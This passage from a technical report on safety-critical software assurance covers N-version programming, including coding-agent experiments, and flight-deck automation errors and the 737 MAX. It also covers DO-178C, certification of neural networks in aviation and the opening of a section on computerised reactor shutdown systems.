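The same mathematics allows for improvement. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The formula becomes

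P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. If the 1% of inputs that are hard under method A are all easy under method B, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. If the two hard sets overlap only as much as expected by chance, on 0.01% of inputs, the probability that both programs fail is one in a million, the same as under independence.

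Bishop describes an example from a reactor-protection experiment. A fault in one program could only make it output 1 instead of 0, and a fault in the matching part of the other could only make it output 0 instead of 1. The two faults could therefore never make both programs wrong on the same input.

It is hard to know beforehand which methods have this effect. Bishop found that varying the programming language, an obvious choice, made little difference to common faults. For systems in which two of three versions must agree, Littlewood and Miller found no simple best way to assign methods without assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

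### Pairing a complex program with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby later found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. Their method relies on the probability that a program has no dangerous faults. Rushby, who calls such a program perfect, also used this probability to explain how aviation certifies software. A perfect program has to meet the requirements that its designers should have written, whereas a correct program only has to meet the written ones.

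Suppose that channel A is complex and channel B is simple enough to have a good chance of being perfect, and that either can keep the system safe. Then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on the demand) × P(B is imperfect)

The probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, because B is either perfect or imperfect before any input arrives, and the difficulty of the input doesn't affect which. Two failure probabilities can't be multiplied this way, since a hard input may make both programs fail. The product is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If tests show that A fails on one demand in a thousand, and an assessor gives B a one-in-a-hundred chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

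The figure for B is a judgement, and the assessor's doubts about the two channels may be connected. For example, both channels might rest on the same misunderstanding of the hazard. Littlewood and Rushby therefore added a separate probability for shared doubts, which multiplying the two channels' figures does not reduce. An assessor who puts it at one in 10,000 cannot claim a lower probability of failure for the pair. The argument also needs a simple channel that can do the safety job alone, which is easier to arrange for shutting down a reactor than for flying an aircraft.

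### What happened in service

On 14 June 2020 a China Airlines Airbus A330 landed at Taipei, and all three of its primary flight-control computers failed at almost the same time at touchdown. The ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes stopped working. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reports that the software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without another such event.

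The three computers were of the same type, so the landing is evidence about duplicate computers, not separately written programs. The A330 also has secondary computers of a different type, but the functions that shorten a landing depended on the primary ones. A backup of a different design protects only the functions it also performs. The event happened once in 8.7 million flights, which is far too rare for a test programme to catch.

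Ashmore and colleagues, at a British defence laboratory, give other cases of identical software failing together. In one, a fault shut down a flight-data server at the British air traffic control company NATS, and then the backup server running the same program. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights. There is less evidence on how independently written programs fail in service. Knight and Leveson cited a report of shared faults in about half of Europe's redundant software systems, but the report gave no rate of joint failure.

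### Versions written by language models

N-version programming stayed rare because it was expensive, but language models have removed most of the expense. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct programs. They gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

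On a million cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The average was 387 failures per program, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of them calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

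Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. Majority voting cut the average from 387 failures to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, which they take as strong evidence that the technique is useful. The details are less encouraging for safety, because voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program but had almost no effect on the shared one. More than half of all individual failures came from a single bad program, which the other two members of any group could usually outvote. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419.

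Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the proportion of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave only 24% of that potential gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pairing of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the best model reached alone.

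As Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. The researchers left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost, and stronger models might share fewer mistakes. Contest problems are also short and precisely specified, which removes one common source of shared faults.

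### What diversity can be credited with

Voting among three versions made failures rarer in every experiment that reported the comparison, though by very different amounts.

| Experiment | Versions | Average failure rate of one version, divided by that of three voting |
|---|---|---|
| Missile program, students (Knight and Leveson) | 27 | About 17 |
| Inertial guidance, NASA (Bishop; Knight and Leveson) | 20 | 4 or 30, depending on the estimate |
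| Flight control, University of Iowa and Rockwell (Bishop) | 12 | About 13 |
| Missile program, coding agents (Ron and colleagues) | 48 | About 3 |

If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 500 at the students' average failure rate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded in *Modelling software design diversity* that diversity clearly brings some gain, but that experts disagree about how much and can hardly assess it for a particular system. Testing cannot measure the gain at the level of reliability airliners need, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

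Independently written programs are more useful where a system has a safe state to fall back on. If a train stops whenever its two programs disagree, they are dangerous only when both are wrong in the same way. An airliner in flight has no safe state, so its computers must keep producing correct commands.

The money spent on N-version programming might also do more good elsewhere. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared the technique with other ways of finding or tolerating faults. In that experiment, extensive testing was also poor at catching the faults that made versions fail together.

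Regulators have used diversity without quantifying it. American nuclear policy can require it as a defence against shared software faults. In aviation, the current software guidelines, DO-178C, note that the degree of dissimilarity between two programs usually cannot be measured. Developers therefore normally still do all the other required work and count dissimilar software as additional protection.

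## Flight deck automation and the late human factors rules

When the A320 was new, automatic thrust systems usually moved the thrust levers as they changed engine power, so pilots could see and feel each change. The A320's levers stay where the pilot leaves them. Under automatic thrust, their position normally sets only the maximum power, and computers vary the power below that limit. If the wing comes too close to stalling, the computers command full thrust wherever the levers are.

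One commenter on the special conditions wanted the FAA to require moving levers, and said the FAA's alternative of "adequate cues" for the crew was too subjective. Another wanted the levers to move at least below 1,500 feet, where pilots rely most on feeling them. The FAA agreed that takeoff, approach and landing deserved special attention, but it would not dictate the means. The final wording required that crews be able to monitor thrust without "exceptional diligence", and to recognise and correct a malfunction or an unsuitable mode without "exceptional skills". Airbus had to show this by analysis and testing, but the condition did not define how to measure diligence or skill.

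Dissimilar computers do nothing to prevent the hazard behind the dispute, which is that the crew can misread what the equipment is doing even when all of it works as designed.

### How crews lose track of the automation

An automatic flight system has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate, and the same control can have a different effect in each. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define a mode error as taking an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. The error comes from mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode is active or what that mode will do. An automation surprise happens when the aircraft then does something the crew did not expect, or does not do something they expected.

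Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation can act without an immediate command, the crew only partly understands it, and the displays give weak feedback. Crews mostly discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, and by then they might have little time to recover.

Some of the evidence came from pilots' own accounts. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline a questionnaire about the flight management system, which steers the aircraft along a route and height profile that the pilots enter. The 135 replies included 54 reports of rejected entries, many of them because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of automatic climbs and descents, and 28 concerned mode changes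 that nobody had commanded.

In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, and the speed rose to the maximum limit.

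Only 15% of the pilots replied, so the survey cannot show how common such events were. Sarter and Woods therefore put 20 pilots through an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in the unusual situations.

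Before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each of 20 pilots how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle engaged. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it, and one of the four who did was unaware of why it was necessary. Seven did not know how to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams, though a pilot might have to leave it immediately to avoid a collision. When the experimenters cut off the signal for the descent path, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the indications had disappeared.

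The pilots described the abandoned takeoff in words, so the result does not show how many would have got it wrong on a runway. They also flew without a second pilot to catch their mistakes. Even so, the gap between routine and unusual tasks is a problem for certification, because a regulator who watched competent pilots fly normal routes would see almost none of these difficulties.

Mode errors and surprises persisted as flight deck automation became more advanced. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, found both in full simulated flights of the A320. Pilots now seemed to have more opportunities to step in too late or not at all, possibly because the systems did more on their own.

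Designers who heard about such cases often told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crew had behaved erratically. Woods and Sarter thought this divided the blame wrongly. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode.

### Strasbourg and Nagoya

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. Its crew had planned a different approach and accepted a change from the controller that left them little time to prepare. The new approach called for a descent angle of about 3.3 degrees. The A320 has one knob for setting a descent, and a separate button determines whether the number means an angle or a vertical speed. The panel showed a 3.3-degree descent as −3.3 and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as −33.

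The difference in the resulting descent is large:

vertical speed = forward speed × tan(angle)

At 150 knots, an aircraft descending at an angle of 3.3 degrees loses roughly 880 feet per minute. This one descended nearly four times as fast. The pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and the aircraft had no system to warn them that they were close to the ground. About a minute after the descent began, it hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

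The French investigators could not prove that the crew had confused the two modes, and the human factors researcher Mica Endsley lists the crash as a possible mode error. But someone had raised the similarity of the two displays during the A320's certification. The authorities accepted it because other displays showed the active mode and because they expected crews to follow procedures for monitoring the descent.

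On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the control column forward to continue landing. The autopilot responded by tilting the horizontal stabiliser to raise the nose, and the pilots could not easily tell how far it had moved. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. In December 1995, a Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight management system.

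### What the FAA's team found in 1996

The FAA set up a human factors group in October 1994, according to FlightGlobal. It included staff from NASA and the European authorities, with advisers from three American universities. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), covered automated airliners from Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team heard concerns about pilots losing track of the automation's mode on every aircraft it covered.

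It found that the rules for certifying airliners gave regulators usable criteria for only one aspect of human performance, the crew's workload. An aircraft could therefore pass because its pilots were not too busy, even if its controls made a particular mistake likely. Certification offices could also reach different decisions about similar designs, because they had to rely on each evaluator's judgement.

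Timing made this worse, because regulators usually assessed the flight deck as a whole during flight tests, near the end of development. If changing the design was too expensive by then, the manufacturer might write a crew procedure to deal with the problem. The team worried that somebody could later drop the procedure without realising it compensated for a design fault. Applicants also often argued that a feature approved on an earlier aircraft should be approved again, which made it hard for regulators to apply what they had learned since.

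The team recommended that certification include a search for features likely to cause crew errors and an assessment of those errors' consequences. It acknowledged that the methods were not ready and warned that developing ones both the industry and the FAA would accept could take "a great deal of time and effort". It also warned that nobody could eliminate all errors without removing the human flexibility that keeps aircraft safe.

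The team made 51 recommendations, according to a British government answer in Hansard (1997). The aviation journalist David Learmount highlighted its remark that economic pressure discourages safety changes that have no strong connection to an accident. Confusing displays are seldom strongly connected to one, because many crews recover and investigators can blame the crews that don't.

### The general rule on equipment used by the crew

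In 1999 the FAA assigned an international working group to turn the recommendation on crew error into a rule. Europe adopted the resulting rule, 25.1302, in September 2007, and the American version took effect in July 2013. Automated cockpits of this kind had entered service in the early 1980s with the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, so the assurance lag was about 25 years in Europe and 30 in the United States.

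The rule applies to equipment that pilots use from their seats. An applicant must show that trained crews can safely do everything the equipment is meant for, using each item alone and all of them together. Controls and information must be clear, and accessible enough for the urgency of the task. Pilots must be able to tell what effect their actions have had if safety depends on knowing it. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and the crew must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help them detect and recover from the errors a regulator can reasonably expect in service. That last requirement does not cover recklessness, sabotage or errors of manual flying skill.

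Applicants can support their case with analysis, simulator evaluations, flight tests and comparisons to earlier designs. Features that are more novel, more complicated or more integrated with other systems should get closer scrutiny. The rule sets no acceptable probability for crew error equivalent to one in a billion per flight hour. It gives regulators legal grounds to object to a display like the one at Strasbourg, but whether they object still depends on whom the applicant tests and in what situations.

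The FAA was still investigating the underlying problem when its rule took effect. In 2006 it had helped launch an update of the 1996 report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) delivered 29 findings and 18 recommendations seven years later, two months after the FAA's rule took effect.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a changed version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the nose rise more readily at high angles of attack than the handling rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

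Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and limited it to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS lowered the nose. It stopped when the pilot used the electric trim switches to raise the nose, but started again five seconds after the pilot released them.

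The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures did not rule out this single-sensor design, because Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major". That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about three seconds. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, reasoning that crews would respond to it as they would to any other runaway stabiliser.

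The prediction about pilot response failed in two crashes. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after its captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The American NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that could cause it. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude, and the pilots had to make sense of it all at once. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilot response followed accepted industry guidance but were incorrect.

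A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot, in a simulator in 2012, had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. An FAA-commissioned review by ten aviation authorities found that Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents, so FAA staff could not easily assess it as one function.

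Treating the MAX as a derivative also let Boeing keep some older features. The FAA's 1996 team had asked the agency to modernise its rule on cockpit warnings, which then covered only lights, and the agency did so in 2010. Boeing obtained an exception from parts of the new rule for the MAX by arguing that full compliance would be impractical. The aircraft therefore entered service in 2017 partly under a standard that the 1996 team had called outdated.

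The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the control column.

### The 2020 certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. It also required the FAA to mandate safety assessments of significant design changes, using realistic pilot response times. After December 2022, the FAA could not certify an airliner that lacked a modern crew-alerting system.

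Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 when that deadline arrived, so Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data to the MAX and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

Other parts of the law took several years to carry out. In 2024 the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards, and gave the largest manufacturers until 2027 to comply. In February 2024 an expert panel that the law had created to examine Boeing criticised the company for, among other things, still giving human factors too little weight.

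### Whether automation made flying safer anyway

Manufacturers can reply that automated airliners crash less often than the aircraft they replaced. The FAA's team accepted this in 1996. Airbus's accident statistics sort jets into four generations, and the newest, which has fly-by-wire controls and protection against stalling, has the lowest fatal accident rate. Automation is probably part of the reason, because it reduces fatigue, navigates more precisely than a person can, and can prevent some of the mistakes that used to kill people.

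That part is hard to measure because the newer aircraft also have better engines and ground-proximity warnings, and their crews train in better simulators. A comparison between generations supports keeping automation in general, but it cannot show that a particular display or control function is safe. Crashes were too rare to show what might cause the next one, so the FAA team also studied incidents and the difficulties pilots had in training.

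Flying was safe on average, but that offered little protection against MCAS. In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if MCAS was not fixed. The agency kept the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on a reminder to pilots of how to respond to a malfunction.

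## From DO-178B to DO-178C and on to machine learning

The human factors rules deal with how pilots use a flight computer. Regulators judge the computer's software by separate guidelines called DO-178. These are published by RTCA, an American advisory body whose recommendations guide the FAA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12. The first edition appeared in 1982, DO-178A in 1985 and DO-178B in December 1992. RTCA approved the current edition, DO-178C, in December 2011. The FAA lets applicants propose other means of compliance, but manufacturers and regulators around the world have used DO-178B or its successor since 1992.

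### Levels and objectives

The aircraft's safety assessment gives each program a design assurance level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. One objective, for example, is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The guidelines mostly leave the method open, but for some objectives they require independence, which means that someone outside the development team does the check. Brosgol and Comar (2010), in *DO-178C*, a talk by two employees of the programming-tools company AdaCore, break down DO-178B's objectives by level:

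| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 25 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 14 |
| C | Major | 57 | 2 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

### From a requirement to a tested program

Suppose that the spoilers on an aircraft's wings must open after landing but never in flight. The developers first write a high-level requirement: open the spoilers if the thrust levers are at idle and the aircraft is on the ground. They then refine it until a programmer can implement it directly. "On the ground" might mean that the landing gear is carrying the aircraft's weight or that the wheels are spinning faster than a set speed. The programmer turns this into a decision in the code:

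if idle and (weight or spinning), then open the spoilers

Reviewers check that each detailed requirement follows from a higher one and that every line of code serves a requirement. Testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The developers then look into any code that never ran. If a requirement or test is missing, they add it. If no input can ever reach the code, they delete it. If the code belongs to an option that this aircraft doesn't use, they have to show that it will stay switched off.

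The amount of coverage depends on the level. At level C the tests must run every statement at least once, and one test that opens the spoilers does this for the line above. Level B adds decision coverage, so the decision as a whole must come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must now show that each condition can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

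| Test | Levers at idle | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the levers, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. If the programmer had accidentally swapped "and" and "or", the spoilers would open in flight whenever the levers were at idle. The program would still pass tests 1 and 2, which are enough for decision coverage, but it would fail test 3. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests compared with 1,024.

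None of these checks would reveal a bad requirement. If the engineers had required a wheel speed too high for a wet runway, where wheels can skid without spinning, the code would still trace to its requirement and pass every test. Rushby found that practically all the flight-software failures in published incident reports came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors.

### Why more checking should mean rarer failures

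The permitted failure rate falls a hundredfold between level B and level A, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. In DO-178B, level A adds only one objective, MC/DC, and requires independence for 11 more of the objectives. This is all evidence that the program is correct, and Rushby asks why more such evidence should make failures rarer by any particular amount. He answers that it raises the probability that the program has no dangerous fault, but somebody still has to estimate that probability. At a workshop in 2006, he described the industry's position more harshly: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried."

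The best evidence that the guidelines work is the accident record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. If that record showed a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, and every imperfect program eventually failed, then a program developed under DO-178B would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of being imperfect.

Rushby doubted this. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had flown for far less than a billion hours. He guessed that recent software failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Manufacturers also test whole systems and aircraft extensively, without counting this towards DO-178B, and he thought those tests alone might limit an imperfect program's failures to one in a thousand. In his deliberately rough calculation, that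 leaves

P(program is imperfect) ≈ 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

On these figures the guidelines would support a one-in-10,000 chance of imperfection, which is useful but a long way from one in a billion.

Factors outside the guidelines may also explain much of the record. Few companies make aircraft systems, most have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus used to supervise their suppliers closely. New generations of airliner arrive 10 or 20 years apart and resemble the previous ones, so a slow committee can keep up. Rushby worried that outsourcing was already weakening some of these protections.

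Rushby's statement about crashes still holds if a "software error" means code that departs from its requirements, because the software in the two 737 MAX crashes did what Boeing had specified. But Rushby himself judges software against what the requirements should have been, and by that standard the statement is no longer true.

### Nineteen years between editions

No revision was under way for the first 12 of the 19 years between DO-178B and DO-178C. A separate committee produced a companion document with 12 corrections, 76 answers to common questions and 15 discussion papers, but the document could only clarify the guidelines, not add to them. In December 2004, RTCA and EUROCAE approved a committee to revise the guidelines, and work began the following March (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*).

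The committee then took almost seven years, about three more than planned, according to Adams's *DO-178C* (2012). Even if it had finished on time, the editions would have been about 16 years apart, so most of the gap came from starting late. About 110 volunteers took part regularly, and they needed nearly unanimous agreement to approve a text.

The committee also disagreed about how much to change DO-178B. In 2005 Michael Holloway of NASA complained to its email forum that the standard mostly prescribed processes, and said the world was moving towards standards that require an argument for safety, known as a safety case. Martyn Thomas, of the British software company Praxis, thought the link between a development process and the properties of the finished system was too weak to justify confidence. The majority preferred a modest revision. They believed DO-178B worked, since software certified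 to level A had caused no deaths in commercial aviation, and that experience with safety cases had been mixed. They set out to cover new methods "without raising the bar".

Developers adopted three of those methods before the new edition came out. In model-based development, engineers draw a program as a diagram, and a tool can generate the code from it. Object-oriented languages package data with the routines that act on it. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program or design has some property.

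Regulators handled such methods project by project, through issue papers in the United States and similar documents in Europe. Their software specialists also published joint papers on recurring problems. Much of the judgement fell to engineers employed by the manufacturers but authorised by the FAA to check compliance. There was still no agreed way to decide how much of the required work a new tool could replace.

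DO-178B allowed an "alternative method" if the applicant showed that it met the intent of an objective, but for most objectives it did not state the intent. Rushby uses MC/DC as his example. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but it has two other benefits. Testers write the tests from the requirements and measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. The same measurement also exposes code that no requirement calls for. An applicant who replaced the tests with a proof might preserve the thoroughness and lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing. Formal methods also faced a more basic difficulty because much of DO-178B's text on verification specifically required tests.

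The revision committee planned to write down the reason for each objective early in its work. Pothon thinks this would have helped settle some of the debates, but the text came too late. It now appears in the companion document to DO-178C.

### What the supplements permit

DO-178C left the core guidelines largely intact and covered the new methods in three supplements. Each supplement adds, changes or removes objectives for developers who use the method it covers.

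The model-based supplement lets developers use a model as a complete statement of a program's requirements or architecture. They must build the model from requirements that exist outside it, so that there is something to check it against. They may use simulation to verify the model and to meet some of the testing objectives. Lionne (2011) explained in *DO-178C / ED-12C Model Based Supplement* that they may not use it to show that the software works with the actual hardware. If a single model serves as both the high-level and the detailed requirements, the developers must test the finished program against both the model and the requirements it was built from. They must also look for functions in the model that are not in those requirements.

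In object-oriented programs, one instruction can call different routines depending on an object's type at run time, which makes the code harder to trace and to cover with tests. The second supplement accepts such programs but adds checks that each of those routines can safely replace the others.

The formal methods supplement lets developers replace some tests with proofs. The mathematical model must represent the software conservatively, and the analysis method may raise false alarms but must never miss an error of the kind it looks for. For some purposes, developers must choose either proof or testing, because they get no credit for combining the two.

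A separate document covers software tools. DO-178B had strict rules for tools that could insert an error, such as code generators, and lighter ones for tools that could only fail to detect one. DO-178C added a stricter category for verification tools that developers use to justify skipping other work.

Some participants told Adams that companies selling these tools had too much influence, especially over the model-based supplement, and that the FAA had too few coding experts to resist them. The FAA said it was aware of the concerns and would treat all applicants equally. It did not expect to issue its own circular on DO-178C until 2013.

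### Why a trained network cannot be traced

A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody derives a weight from a requirement.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, contrasts trained networks with the usual design process, in which designers work out each detailed requirement from a higher one and can justify the connection. In a trained network, the weights take the place of the detailed requirements. There may be thousands of them, and no one can explain how any particular weight serves the system's purpose.

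Developers can still apply DO-178C to the code that runs the network, and the code may well pass because it is mainly a loop that multiplies and adds. It contains few decisions, so a handful of tests can cover it completely. Those tests would reveal very little about how the network responds to other inputs, which depends on the weights. Engineers also have trouble listing the ways a network might fail, since they may not be able to identify abnormal behaviour in advance. The FAA expects its general rules, which require equipment to do its job without unacceptable hazards, to remain adequate for networks that stay fixed after training, but it considers the existing software guidance inadequate for them. It gives lower priority to networks that keep learning in service and has left them to research.

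### Where the new rules stand

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. It is writing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, the first issue will cover only networks that learn from examples with known answers and do not change in service. It also excludes any use above level C, where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee chose these limits to guard against the uncertainty of a new technology.

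The draft has a W-shaped development process, which *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes as two V-shaped cycles of building and checking. Developers design and validate the trained model in the first cycle, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there in the second. DO-178C still applies to the ordinary software.

SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments by April 2025. That August the committee hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee plans to finish a first analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, in June 2027.

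In Europe, EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of the rules, to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

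The FAA's roadmap gave no date for a general circular on machine learning. In 2024 the agency thought Europe and the United States might agree on methods for highly critical trained systems between 2027 and 2029. Until then it is using issue papers and special conditions for individual projects, much as it did with the A320. It wants companies to build up experience with less critical functions first. Some have managed this with existing methods. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites work up to level C, including a network that recognises runway signs.

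### Pairing a network with a table of corrections

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked through an approach meant for the higher levels, using the example of ACAS X, a new family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. Its designers calculate the best advice for every combination of positions, headings and other conditions, and store it in a table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can reproduce the table in far less space but gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

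The researchers train a network on the table, then compare its answer with the table's for every entry. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the input and the correct answer in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if the input is not there. The combination, called a Safety Net, therefore gives the same answer as the original table for every entry. Nobody has to trace the weights, because the table is a complete specification and the researchers have checked the network against every entry in it.

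They tried this on simplified, open-source versions of the system. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 nodes each, and gave the right answer for at least 97% of entries. With the corrections included, the horizontal version was almost 1,000 times smaller than its table and the vertical version more than 10 times smaller.

The guarantee holds only at the points listed in the table, but real aircraft also fly through the conditions in between. An earlier study checked continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The full ACAS X tables cover up to 10,000 times as many conditions as the simplified ones. If the original table contains bad advice, the Safety Net will reproduce it exactly.

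The approach also requires a complete table of right answers, which nobody can write for a task like finding a runway in a camera image. For such systems, the FAA and NASA are studying the Overarching Properties framework, which Holloway, the NASA critic of DO-178B, set out in 2022. A developer would argue that the specified behaviour is right, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. The FAA expects the last point to be the hardest to show for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the framework to a level A network that helps line an aircraft up with the runway. The paper describes this as a strong foundation but says that making the method robust and practical will take further work.

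## The first computerised reactor shutdown systems

Nuclear regulators set a much easier reliability target for reactor protection systems than aviation's one failure in a billion hours. Even so, licensing the first computerised systems in Canada and Britain took years of extra work.

### What a protection system does

A protection system compares measurements, such as coolant temperature and the flow of neutrons in the core, with fixed limits. When a measurement passes its limit, the channel that detects this votes to shut down, or trip, the reactor. If enough of the three or four channels vote to trip, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The system also starts pumps and operates valves to limit the consequences of the fault. Welbourne, who used to work for the British nuclear engineering company NNC, estimates in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and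 Nuclear Power* that about 80 logic diagrams can represent everything the protection system does in a pressurised water reactor.

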